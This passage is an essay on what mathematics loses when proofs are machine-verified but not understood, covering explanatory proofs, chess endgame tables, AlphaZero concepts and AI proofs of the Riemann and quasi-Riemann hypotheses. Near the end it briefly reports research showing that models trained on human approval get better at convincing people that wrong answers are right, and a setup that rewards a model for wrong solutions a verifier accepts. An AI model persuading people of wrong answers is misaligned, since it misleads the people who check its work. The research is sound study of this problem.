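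Emily Sullivan thinks that a lack of evidence linking a model to the world limits understanding, and that opacity is often the wrong thing to worry about. Doctors already know that the look of a mole is related to skin cancer, so an opaque program that classifies photographs of moles can add to what they understand. A program meant to detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces has no comparable evidence behind it.

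The asthma rule largely supports her view. It was readable and accurately described the records, and people needed outside knowledge about intensive care to see that it was dangerous. But opacity made the missing link harder to find. The researchers rejected the neural networks because they could not list the other patterns that needed the same scrutiny.

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, distinguishes using an opaque model to discover something from using it to justify a belief. If scientists have independent grounds for accepting what the model led them to, its opacity need not weaken their result. A crystallographer can start from an AlphaFold prediction and correct it against her own X-ray data, and engineers can measure a chip's performance no matter how it was designed. But a hospital that sends a patient home because of a risk score has only the score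 as justification, and it may not discover an error until the patient returns as an emergency.

### When to rely on what no one can explain

It is reasonable to rely on an unexplained solution when people have tested it on the same kind of case, measuring the outcome that matters, and the remaining risk is acceptable. How much risk is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure would do and whether anyone would notice it in time. A wrong protein structure may waste a few months in a laboratory that was going to run the experiment anyway. Rejecting an opaque system also carries risk, since a less accurate model also sends home some patients who should have stayed in hospital.

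A user doesn't need to understand how the model works, but she should be able to find out who tested it, on which cases, and what they counted as a failure. She also needs the failure rate for cases like hers, and a way to tell when a case is unlike those tested. For the pneumonia model, a doctor could have asked how many of the asthma patients in the records had been treated at home. If hardly any had, she could not have judged from the records whether it was safe to send another asthma patient home.

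## What is lost when a result is verified but not understood

Even a short, correct proof can leave a reader wondering why its theorem is true. One example is the proof by induction that 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2. The formula holds for n = 1, where both sides are 1. If it holds for some n, adding n + 1 to both sides makes the right-hand side n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1), which equals (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, so the formula also holds for n + 1. It therefore holds for every positive whole number.

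Another proof starts with the sum from 1 to n written twice, forwards and then backwards underneath. The 1 is above n, the 2 is above n − 1, and so on, so each of the n columns adds up to n + 1. The two sums together are n(n + 1), so each is n(n + 1)/2. Park (2026), in *The Wandering Must Continue*, uses the case n = 100 to distinguish establishing a result from understanding it. Adding the numbers one by one establishes that the total is 5,050, but understanding begins with seeing that each of the hundred columns adds up to 101.

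Both proofs are correct, but many readers find that only the pairing shows why the formula holds. The induction also requires knowing the formula in advance, while the pairing produces it.

### What makes a proof explanatory

In 1978 the philosopher Mark Steiner tried to define the difference between a proof that explains a theorem and one that only verifies it. On his account, an explanatory proof visibly depends on a property that characterises something in the theorem, and changing that thing while keeping the idea of the proof gives a new theorem. For example, the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n can be found by writing them in order, writing them in reverse underneath, and adding each column. Every column has the same total because the numbers are equally spaced. With the odd numbers 1, 3, 5, …, 2n − 1, each of the n columns adds up to 2n, and together they count the sum twice, so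 the sum is n². With the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16, the columns add up to 17 or 13, and a reader can see that the method fails because the spacing is uneven.

Steiner's critics doubted that one definition could cover every explanatory proof. Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu found a proof about infinite series that a mathematician had singled out as explanatory but that did not fit Steiner's definition. Michael Resnik and David Kushner argued that a proof explains only as an answer to a particular question, so it may satisfy one reader and not another.

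The induction supports their point. A reader who is used to thinking about differences between successive terms may notice that n(n + 1)/2 grows by n + 1 at each step, just as the sum does, and that two sequences that start equal and grow by the same amount at each step must stay equal. For her, the induction explains why the formula holds. Philosophers also disagree about what she has gained. According to an essay in Boston Review, no two people who have recently analysed mathematical understanding describe it in the same way.

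Whether a proof is explanatory may depend on who is reading it, but a proof that nobody can follow explains nothing to anyone.

William Thurston and Gian-Carlo Rota both saw understanding as the aim of proof. Thurston wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the controversy over the four colour theorem arose because people wanted to understand a proof, and had little to do with doubts about the theorem's truth. Rota held that a verification is a proof but may not give the reason a theorem is true, and that mathematicians keep looking until they find that reason. He valued Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem more for what it made possible than for the theorem itself.

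The desire that Thurston described is still strong. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December 2026 to hear Thorne talk about it. But this desire doesn't show that anything is lost when a proof is not understood. Rota's remark suggests a better test, which is what people can do with a proof they understand that they can't do with a certificate.

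### What people can no longer do

Mathematicians who verify a result without understanding it may lose methods for other problems. Wiles proved part of a conjecture about elliptic curves, and because other mathematicians had studied his argument, they were able to extend his methods and prove all of it within about six years. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) conclude in *The Industrialization of Noise* that a machine's proof is effectively useless if a graduate student can't get a new way of thinking out of it. That goes too far, since Axiom used AI to extend the method of the Riemann proof before anyone could explain it.

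Some AI proofs are readable, and people can learn methods from them just as they can from readable proofs by humans. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) describes how Liam Price, an amateur, gave GPT-5.4 Pro a problem that mathematicians had worked on for 60 years. They had all started from Paul Erdős's probabilistic framing. The model's proof took a different route and was less than a page long. Jared Lichtman of Stanford called it a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea that God keeps a book of the most elegant proofs.

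A result is harder to generalise without an explanation. Nobody can tell from the 200-terabyte certificate about Pythagorean triples what would happen with three colours instead of two. The Jacobian counterexample was little more help at first, but once people had traced it to cubic equations, Gao could generalise it.

Relying on verification instead of understanding makes some errors easier to catch and others harder. Programs are better than readers at finding a wrong step. Axiom's agents, for example, caught a mistake that group theorists had missed for forty years. But a kernel can't detect that somebody has proved the wrong theorem, while a person who follows the proof often can. Someone reading a proof of the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem that requires c < a would see at once that it was far too easy, but she couldn't notice such a problem in 13 million lines that she can't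 read. This loss is small for the Riemann hypothesis, because its formal statement was short and was written before the proof.

DeMillo and Lipton's best example concerns definitions. Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces is V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Euler had no precise definition of the solids he meant, and later mathematicians found exceptions. A picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians argued over such cases for about a hundred years before they reached a rigorous definition. They also found a more general rule, in which each hole through a solid lowers the total by 2. Someone who had only a certificate that the formula holds for solids without holes would have no reason to think about holes, even though the theorem is true.

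Formal proof doesn't have to prevent discoveries like this. Euler would have had to define his solids before he could state the theorem in Lean, and an AI agent that tried to prove it with too broad a definition might well have found the picture frame counterexample. People would miss the better definition only if they let the agent repair the statement and never looked at what it had changed.

In teaching, the loss is plain even with the sum of the first n whole numbers. Pupils who know only that a program has verified the formula n(n + 1)/2 can add the numbers from 1 to 100. A pupil who knows the pairing argument can also add the hundred numbers 3, 7, 11, …, 399, because the first and last add up to 402, as does each of the other 49 pairs, which gives 20,100. A teacher needs an explanation like this to pass on. In research mathematics, a conversation may be enough to convey one. Gamburd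 (2026) recounts in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that Tristan Buckmaster took half an hour on the telephone to explain to Terence Tao the main ideas of his work with Alpöge on fluid flow, which had also used AI and Lean.

Thurston's essay contains a warning about judgement, the ability to see what to ask next. Early in his career he proved a series of strong theorems about foliations, ways of filling a space with layers. Within a couple of years mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He thought there was plenty left to do, but his papers had given others results without the way of thinking they needed to continue. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into sharing how he thought.

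*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) gives a smaller example. As he was leaving research, David Bessis announced what he considers his best theorem in an informal remark on the last slide of a talk. He hoped that a younger mathematician would develop it, but he now thinks that claiming the result removed anyone's incentive to write it up. Thurston and Bessis both understood their theorems, so these losses came from not sharing what they knew. A machine's proof that nobody understands could have the same effect on a field, and there would be no author who could explain it.

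### What an unread proof is worth

The dispute of 2026 is partly about what counts as a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be intelligible and shareable. Such a proof gives a mathematician reasons that don't depend on anyone's word, because she can in principle check it herself. Ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, and the usual explanation for their reliability is that somebody could turn each one into a formal proof. This makes formal proof the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the large number of AI-generated formal proofs may lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal.

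Duede had argued, with Davey, that a mathematician can know a theorem a priori by relying on a transparent checker. That is compatible with Duede's other position, which concerns what a proof should give her besides knowledge that the theorem is true. DeMillo and Lipton hold the more extreme view that an unreadable machine proof doesn't function as a proof at all and conveys only one bit of information, whether the theorem was verified. Even if they are right, that bit would be very valuable if it settled the Riemann hypothesis.

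Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value. By epistemic value, they mean that a proof suits the purposes for which mathematicians use proofs. Kempe's faulty proof of the four colour theorem shows why correctness may not be necessary, since mathematicians built the correct proofs on its ideas. Weatherall and Wolfson think logicians designed formal systems to capture reasoning that already worked, so a good proof doesn't get its value from the formal version that somebody could write.

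Weatherall and Wolfson argue that generating correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics. They draw on a thought experiment that Yehuda Rav published in 1999, in which an oracle could determine whether any mathematical statement was true. Rav thought this would end mathematics, because people invent their methods and concepts while searching for proofs.

The thought experiment supports a weaker claim, that an oracle's verdicts would be worth less than verdicts with reasons. A mathematician would still be glad to learn that a lemma was false before she spent a year trying to prove it. She also gets more from a Lean file than from an oracle, because the file contains every step and she can search it for ideas. Rav's further claim that automated provers can't have new ideas looks doubtful after Claude's suggestion about theta lifts.

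Bessis mainly objects to how mathematicians are rewarded. They earn recognition for theorems, but he quotes Thurston's view that the real product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding". An unreadable Lean proof supplies a theorem, but not the understanding that Bessis thinks the profession exists to produce. *Bewiesen, nicht verstanden* (2026) recalls that in April Bessis imagined an AI laboratory releasing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in two million lines of Lean, a scenario he considered unlikely. The actual proof came seven months later and was 17 million lines long. An obvious reply, which François Charton of Axiom gave to Physics World, is that software can also translate Lean back into language that mathematicians can work with. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof suggests that this can be done in outline, but the guide's thirteen unproved hypotheses show how much such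 a translation may leave out.

An opposing view, attributed to the mathematician Timothy Nguyen, is that truths are worth having whether or not we can understand them. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) describes a similar position, which it calls accelerationist. Its supporters point out that people used calculus for more than a century before anyone made it rigorous. But Newton understood a great deal about calculus and lacked the verification, the reverse of the present case. Balmer's formula is a better comparison. Physicists had it for 28 years before Bohr explained it, and it was worth having throughout, partly because it gave him something definite to explain.

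Hardly anyone in this debate would rather not know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and hardly anyone would turn down an explanation. They disagree more about who should get credit, money and attention. Park fears that universities and funding bodies will conclude that they no longer need to pay people to understand proofs that machines can find and check. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof of the hypothesis, has not decided what to do. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules date from a "pre-AI era", according to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

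### Theorems that lose their condition

If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis were verified but not understood, mathematicians could still use everything that depends only on the hypothesis being true. Theorems proved on the assumption that it is true would no longer need that condition, though nobody could explain why it is true.

One of them is a test for prime numbers that Gary Miller described in 1976. To test a number n, you raise a small number a to certain powers and check the remainders on division by n. The remainders always fit a particular pattern if n is prime, but for some values of a they may also fit it if n is composite. For 2,047, which is 23 × 89, they fit for a = 2 but not for a = 3. Miller proved that if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, every composite number fails the test for some small a. Eric Bach later showed that it is enough to try every a up to 2(ln n)²,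 which is at most about 106,000 values for a 100-digit number. Until November 2026, passing all these tests proved that a number was prime only if the hypothesis was true, but the proof no longer depends on that assumption.

Mathematicians understand most of this, but they can't explain the hypothesis itself. The values of a that fail to expose n as composite all lie in a smaller group, and if the hypothesis is true, no such group contains every small number. The practical gain is modest, because a method from 2002 can prove primality without the hypothesis, and people usually try a few random values of a and accept a tiny risk of error.

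DeMillo and Lipton see little value in removing such conditions. They say that nobody goes through the literature deleting the word "if", and that a conditional theorem is valid whether or not its condition is true. They are right that the theorem is valid, but nobody can rely on its conclusion until somebody establishes the condition.

Some results remain conditional because they assume more than Alpöge's release covers. In 1967 Christopher Hooley assumed a version of the hypothesis for other number systems and proved from it that there are infinitely many primes p like 7, for which the decimal expansion of 1/p repeats only after p − 1 digits (1/7 is 0.142857 repeating).

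### Permanent loss or delay

Explanations often arrive late. The Jacobian counterexample was explained after a day. The prime number theorem, which describes how common primes are among large numbers, had been proved for about fifty years before Erdős and Atle Selberg found a proof that avoids complex analysis. After fifty years, the four colour theorem still has no explanation that satisfies people like Thomassen. A late explanation can still restore methods, generalisations and definitions, so these are lost only until it arrives.

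Yu and Jia give a reason to think that people will never understand some proofs. Logicians have proved that some true statements have no short proof in a given formal system, and Yu and Jia think it plausible that AI systems are already producing proofs that can't be made much shorter. They propose that every machine proof should come with a shortened version that a reader can follow, but they admit that some proofs may have no such version, which would leave part of mathematics beyond human understanding.

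Some theorems may be true for no reason that a human mind can grasp. If so, people lose no explanation by letting a machine find the proof, because there was none they could have understood. The Riemann proof is not yet evidence that such theorems exist, since Anthropic's team soon replaced it with a far shorter one. Length alone does not prevent understanding, as Solomon's 25 slides on the classification of finite simple groups show. Logicians have also shown that a statement whose proofs are all very long in one system can have a short proof in a stronger one.

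Gamburd worries more about the pace. Companies train their models to satisfy a proof checker, which accepts unreadable proofs as well as readable ones. AI systems could therefore produce unreadable proofs faster than people can explain them, and the backlog would keep growing even if people could eventually understand any one proof in it.

The loss most likely to last is that of people who can explain the results. Park estimates that it takes ten to fifteen years to train a mathematician, mostly through apprenticeship. Universities can cut that training for reasons unrelated to AI. In September 2023 West Virginia University voted to end its master's and doctoral programmes in mathematics to close a budget deficit. If many universities did the same because machines can prove theorems, the Lean files would survive, but it could take a generation to train people who can understand them.

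## Recovering understanding after the solution is found

Since the 1970s, when computers began to produce endgame tables, chess players have been trying to learn from solutions that nobody understands. An endgame table lists every position with a given small set of pieces, along with the result of perfect play and, for a win, the number of moves it takes.

### Chess endings with perfect answers

A program builds such a table backwards from checkmate. Suppose White has a king and queen and Black has a king and rook. The program lists every arrangement of the four pieces, once with each side to move, and marks those in which Black is checkmated. It then marks every position in which White can move to a marked one, and every position in which Black must move to a marked one. It repeats these two steps until it finds nothing new to mark. The round in which it marks a position gives the number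 of moves to mate, and White can't force a win from any unmarked position.

Anyone can follow this argument that the table is correct, but the table doesn't explain why one move wins in 20 moves and another in 23.

Masters regarded queen against rook as a routine win until 1977, when Ken Thompson of Bell Labs used his endgame table to defend with the rook against Walter Browne, a US champion. Browne started from a position that can be won in 31 moves with perfect play, but failed to win within the 50 moves the rules allow. He studied the ending, tried again and won on the 50th move.

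Two bishops against a knight is much harder to learn. Since 1851 players had believed that the knight's side could draw by setting up a certain defensive position. Thompson's 1983 table refuted this, but the win can take 66 moves. Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, wanted to know whether an expert could learn the ending from the table. John Roycroft, who edited a magazine about endgame studies, worked on it for a long time, eventually consulting the table, but did not master it.

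Masters usually play towards intermediate goals, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. In the longest wins, dozens of moves can pass without reaching any goal a master could name, while the number of remaining moves in the table falls by one each time. The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé looked at six-piece endings that take more than 200 moves to win, and thought a grandmaster would play them no better than someone who had learned chess the day before.

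Michie argued that people can use knowledge only if it falls within what he called the human window. A table of millions of positions takes too much memory, and working everything out from the rules takes too much calculation. A person needs something in between, such as a few concepts that each cover many positions. The British grandmaster John Nunn found some in the 1990s. He searched the tables for positions in which whichever player has to move is worse off, and used them as landmarks in books that players can learn from. So people can recover some understanding from a table, but they have to supply the concepts.

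### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

People may be able to learn more from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Unlike a table, it uses a neural network to evaluate positions it has never seen. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract concepts from the network and teach them to people.

AlphaZero's network converts each position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a weighted sum of these numbers, which is high when the concept is present. To find one, they took AlphaZero's preferred line of play from a position and several worse lines it had considered. They looked for the simplest weighted sum that was higher for the preferred line at every step, or lower at every step if the plan was to avoid something. They used only positions where two strong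 versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, which favoured ideas the program had learned late.

Fewer than 2% of the candidates proved both useful and new. The researchers tested each one by training an earlier version of the network on positions that illustrated it, then checking whether that version chose AlphaZero's move in new positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Of those left, 27.1% failed a test of novelty because patterns from human games described them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

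Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, saw AlphaZero's choices, and tried more puzzles. They were given no explanation in words, so they had to work out the ideas from examples. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often afterwards. In one position, most players would capture with a rook and continue their attack on the kingside. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board.

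This is encouraging but limited evidence. Schut and colleagues compared each of the four grandmasters only with that player's earlier results, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style of play. They had a better comparison for the student network, which learned much less from random positions than from examples of a concept. The grandmasters may also have chosen AlphaZero's moves without knowing why they were good, although their comments suggested that they understood many of the plans. And the researchers had already discarded every concept that the student network couldn't learn, so the experiment doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire.

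### Unpacking the quasi-Riemann proof

Mathematicians have an advantage over the grandmasters, because a proof has to include its steps. On 6 October 2026, six weeks before the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, OpenAI released an AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. *The Waring-Goldbach problem in short intervals under the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) defines it as the claim that, for some fixed θ less than 1, the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than θ. The full hypothesis would allow θ = 1/2. OpenAI's model proved the claim for θ = 7/8.

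A fixed θ is enough for many purposes, because it makes the error in estimates about primes up to x smaller than x by a fixed power of x. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026) that the vast majority of the Riemann hypothesis's consequences follow from the weaker version.

The proof for 7/8 is 199 pages long and has a Lean version. OpenAI also published a 49-page proof for 11/12, a weaker bound, and experts concentrated on that one because it was much easier to read. Antipov (2026) reports in *Модель OpenAI нашла лазейку в гипотезе Римана, которую математики упускали годами* that several specialists independently reconstructed the main argument within two weeks. One reconstruction was about half a page long, and others were seven to thirteen pages. Xie (2026) notes in *What the Machine Invented* that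 people had edited the 11/12 version, which partly explains its readability.

The experts found no new concepts in the proof. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", some of which he and Radziwiłł had developed for a different problem. The model's key step was to choose a family of functions to which all these ideas applied.

A later proof shows how such a family helps. Ji (2026), in *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)*, set out to write a shorter and more readable argument and accepted a much weaker bound, 599/600. The idea was Ji's, and the model GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first draft. A zero too far to the right would force a certain sum over numbers of size up to X to be almost as large as X, so Ji has to show that the sum is smaller. Nobody knows how to estimate it directly. Ji therefore places it in a large family of related sums and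 adds them all together:

1. Poisson summation, a standard way of turning a sum over grid points into a sum over frequencies, rewrites the total in terms of Gauss sums. These have a known symmetry, which Ji uses to show that the total is small.
2. A published theorem limits how many of the other sums in the family can be large, and so limits their combined contribution.
3. Subtracting that contribution from the total leaves the original sum, which must therefore be small too.

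A mathematician who has followed this can see what to change. Ji used fourth powers and whole-number combinations of 1 and i where OpenAI's model had used cubes and a different number system. That is good evidence of understanding, even with a model as co-writer. But on 23 October, Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* quoted Dunn as saying he and others were still trying to understand what made the arguments work and how far the method could go.

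Other papers from that October needed less understanding. *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) takes the 7/8 theorem as a hypothesis and states that its author examined neither the proof nor the Lean code. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adjusts the parameters of the argument to lower the bound below 7/8, with Lean proofs of the result. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (Sang, 2026) needed a level of understanding between these two. Sang used AI to read OpenAI's proof, had an idea for improving one estimate and developed it with an AI system, but did not verify the results that the improvement relies on.

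The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in November made all these bounds obsolete. Anyone who had used only the 7/8 theorem could replace it with a stronger one, but those who had learned the method may still be able to use it on problems that the later proof doesn't cover.

### A technique reused within a week

People recovered the idea behind another AI result even faster. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with unit spacing, each point has four neighbours at distance 1, which gives about 2n pairs. If the spacing is 1/5, each point has twelve such neighbours, because 3² + 4² = 5², and this gives about 6n pairs. Still finer grids raise the number per point without limit, but extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than these grids, so that for any fixed ε > 0 the number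 of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

OpenAI published a counterexample in May 2026. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that human researchers adapted its central technique a week later to disprove another major conjecture. Adapting a technique to a different problem requires more than following each step, so some people must have understood the counterexample well within days. Like the Jacobian counterexample, it was a construction that experts could analyze.

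Xie looked for reusable techniques more systematically. OpenAI's October release, which included the quasi-Riemann proof, covered 372 problem families. Xie had an AI system read 38 of them, chosen because their problems were famous. The system usually picked out up to three new techniques in each and searched the literature for earlier versions. One was a lemma about circuits, which OpenAI's paper had used only for circuits three layers deep. Xie reports a proof that extends the result to every fixed depth. That is one reuse from 38 families within a month. Xie had not compiled any of the Lean code or checked the proofs as a whole.

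### Proofs that are slower to digest

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of 8 September was received less well. It has 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean, which some ten thousand software agents produced in 88 hours. Gamburd wrote soon afterwards that, as far as was publicly known, no human had read it in full. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) doubted that it had yet given mathematicians the kind of understanding they expect from a proof. Both judgments came early, so they are better evidence that understanding such a proof is slow than that it is impossible.

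Length can't be the whole explanation, since the 7/8 proof is longer. But experts approached it through a short proof of a weaker theorem. Anyone who releases a long AI proof could help readers in the same way by asking the model to prove the weakest interesting result that still needs the main idea.

Even the person best placed to read a proof may need time to understand it. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved a theorem about repeated quantum games and left open a stronger version, which an OpenAI model later proved. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the model's proof starts where his paper stopped and gets past the limits of his strategy, but that he will need some time to digest it. He found the document OpenAI supplied to describe the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque".

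### Shortening, mapping and explaining formal proofs

When a proof exists mainly as Lean code, people can use software to make it more accessible, most simply by shortening it. Counts of the rewritten Riemann proof range from 76,000 lines to about 300,000, so it is at least fifty times shorter than the original. A shorter proof contains less irrelevant material, but it may still be unreadable. A program designed only to shorten proofs could also delete a detour that shows where an idea comes from.

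A dependency map shows which results a proof uses at each point. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into 14 components and links each step to the Lean source. It describes the argument as one hard estimate followed by two well-understood transformations. A kernel has checked that the Riemann hypothesis follows if the estimate is assumed. Readers can therefore trust that the estimate is the hard part, even if they don't understand how to prove it.

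Maps may also help to explain why AI proofs seem unfamiliar. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI and human proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* by the earlier results each proof cites. The citations in different AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to those in the human proofs, and the gap between AI and human proofs tended to be wider for more complex propositions. A reader trained on human proofs will have less idea what to expect next in an AI proof, though its different structure isn't necessarily worse.

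The most ambitious tool is a model that writes an exposition. The exposition may not match the proof that the kernel checked, as happened with the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code, so careful authors mark where this could happen. McBurnett describes a 73-page account of the Riemann proof, produced by Jimmie Adriazola with Claude, that lists every step it takes on trust. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of the hypothesis but does not derive one crucial arithmetic bound, as Holtz states. Like the map, the accounts by Holtz and Rubinstein leave the hard estimate to the Lean code.

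### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers could instead train models to produce readable solutions from the start. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI studied this with school-level word problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. When they trained a model only to get the right answers, its solutions became harder to check, and human judges with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging them as they did judging solutions from a less heavily trained model.

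Kirchner and colleagues then added a smaller model, the verifier, to judge whether solutions were correct. They rewarded the larger model in an honest role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in a second role for wrong solutions that it accepted. They retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process. The verifier became better at detecting wrong solutions, and people became more accurate at checking the solutions that the model wrote in its honest role. However, the larger model's accuracy improved less than it had with training for correctness alone.

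The wrong solutions turned out to be important to the method. Later in 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that ordinary training on human approval can make a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right. A developer who rewards explanations that readers like could therefore get persuasive explanations instead of accurate ones.

Proof assistants have since weakened the reason for this kind of training in mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues wanted legible solutions so that people could check them, but a proof assistant's kernel can check an illegible proof just as well. A solution can also be easy to check but hard to understand, like McKay's proof about finite groups. Training for understanding would need a different reward, such as whether a reader can solve a related problem afterwards. Schut and colleagues selected concepts using a reward of that kind, with a neural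 network as the reader.

### Tao's proposal to reward digestion

People will do more to recover understanding if the work helps their careers. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), based on Tao's lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians that July, divides problem solving into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to accept and digest it, and working it into the standard theory of the subject. In the last stage, a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this stage the slowest and most valuable.

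Mathematicians used to be able to reward people just for finding proofs, because anyone who found a hard proof usually understood it and wanted to explain it. Tao expects AI to break this connection and make proofs, once scarce, abundant. He wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for exposition, refereeing and finding the right proof. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result should not publish it, even if they have a formal proof.

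Useful theorems could still be made public under the rule. People could record a formal proof in a public registry, where others could rely on it, and reserve journal publication for results that someone can explain. Alpöge did something close to this when he released the Riemann proof as a result he still had to learn.

The number of results is a bigger problem. Suppose each family in the October release needed five experts for two weeks, roughly what the quasi-Riemann proof seems to have taken. The 372 families would then need 3,720 weeks of expert work, or about 80 working years, while OpenAI's models spent an average of three hours on each result. More than 3,000 mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics, and if they shared this work equally, each would need little more than a week. But perhaps only a few dozen people can judge a new argument about cubic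 Gauss sums. Tao reports that a database of Erdős's problems already contained dozens of AI-generated proofs by August, and that for many of them no expert had volunteered to check and vouch for the result.

Some experts may also refuse to do this work. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) objects that mathematicians did not ask for it. Better rewards might persuade some people to spend time on it, but they can't quickly create new experts in a narrow field. According to The Decoder, Timothy Gowers worries that fewer people will spend years becoming experts, and that mathematics could soon have a vast literature and nobody left who really understands it.

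Tao distrusts rewards for proofs because once a measure becomes a target, people and programs learn to satisfy it without achieving what it was supposed to measure. Rewards for digesting proofs could fail for the same reason. If universities rewarded people for the number of expositions they produced, models could write thousands. Tao already finds that AI-written mathematics often dwells on trivialities and hurries past the interesting steps. He also warns that a text can be too polished. Human authors tend to slow down or apologise where they struggled, which shows readers where to pay attention, and a model may leave out these signals. A talk is harder to fake than a written exposition, as long as experts in the audience can ask questions that the speaker hasn't prepared for.

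Tao's proposal is workable if mathematicians digest only some proofs. They don't need the right proof of every theorem, and October's experience suggests that they can digest an important one in weeks when specialists care about it and a short version exists. Choosing which ones to digest then becomes a large part of the work. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) objects that Tao's stages begin only once somebody has a claim to prove. Deciding which of several hundred proofs contains an idea worth learning takes the same kind of judgement as deciding which question to ask, and mathematicians have to decide before they understand the proofs.
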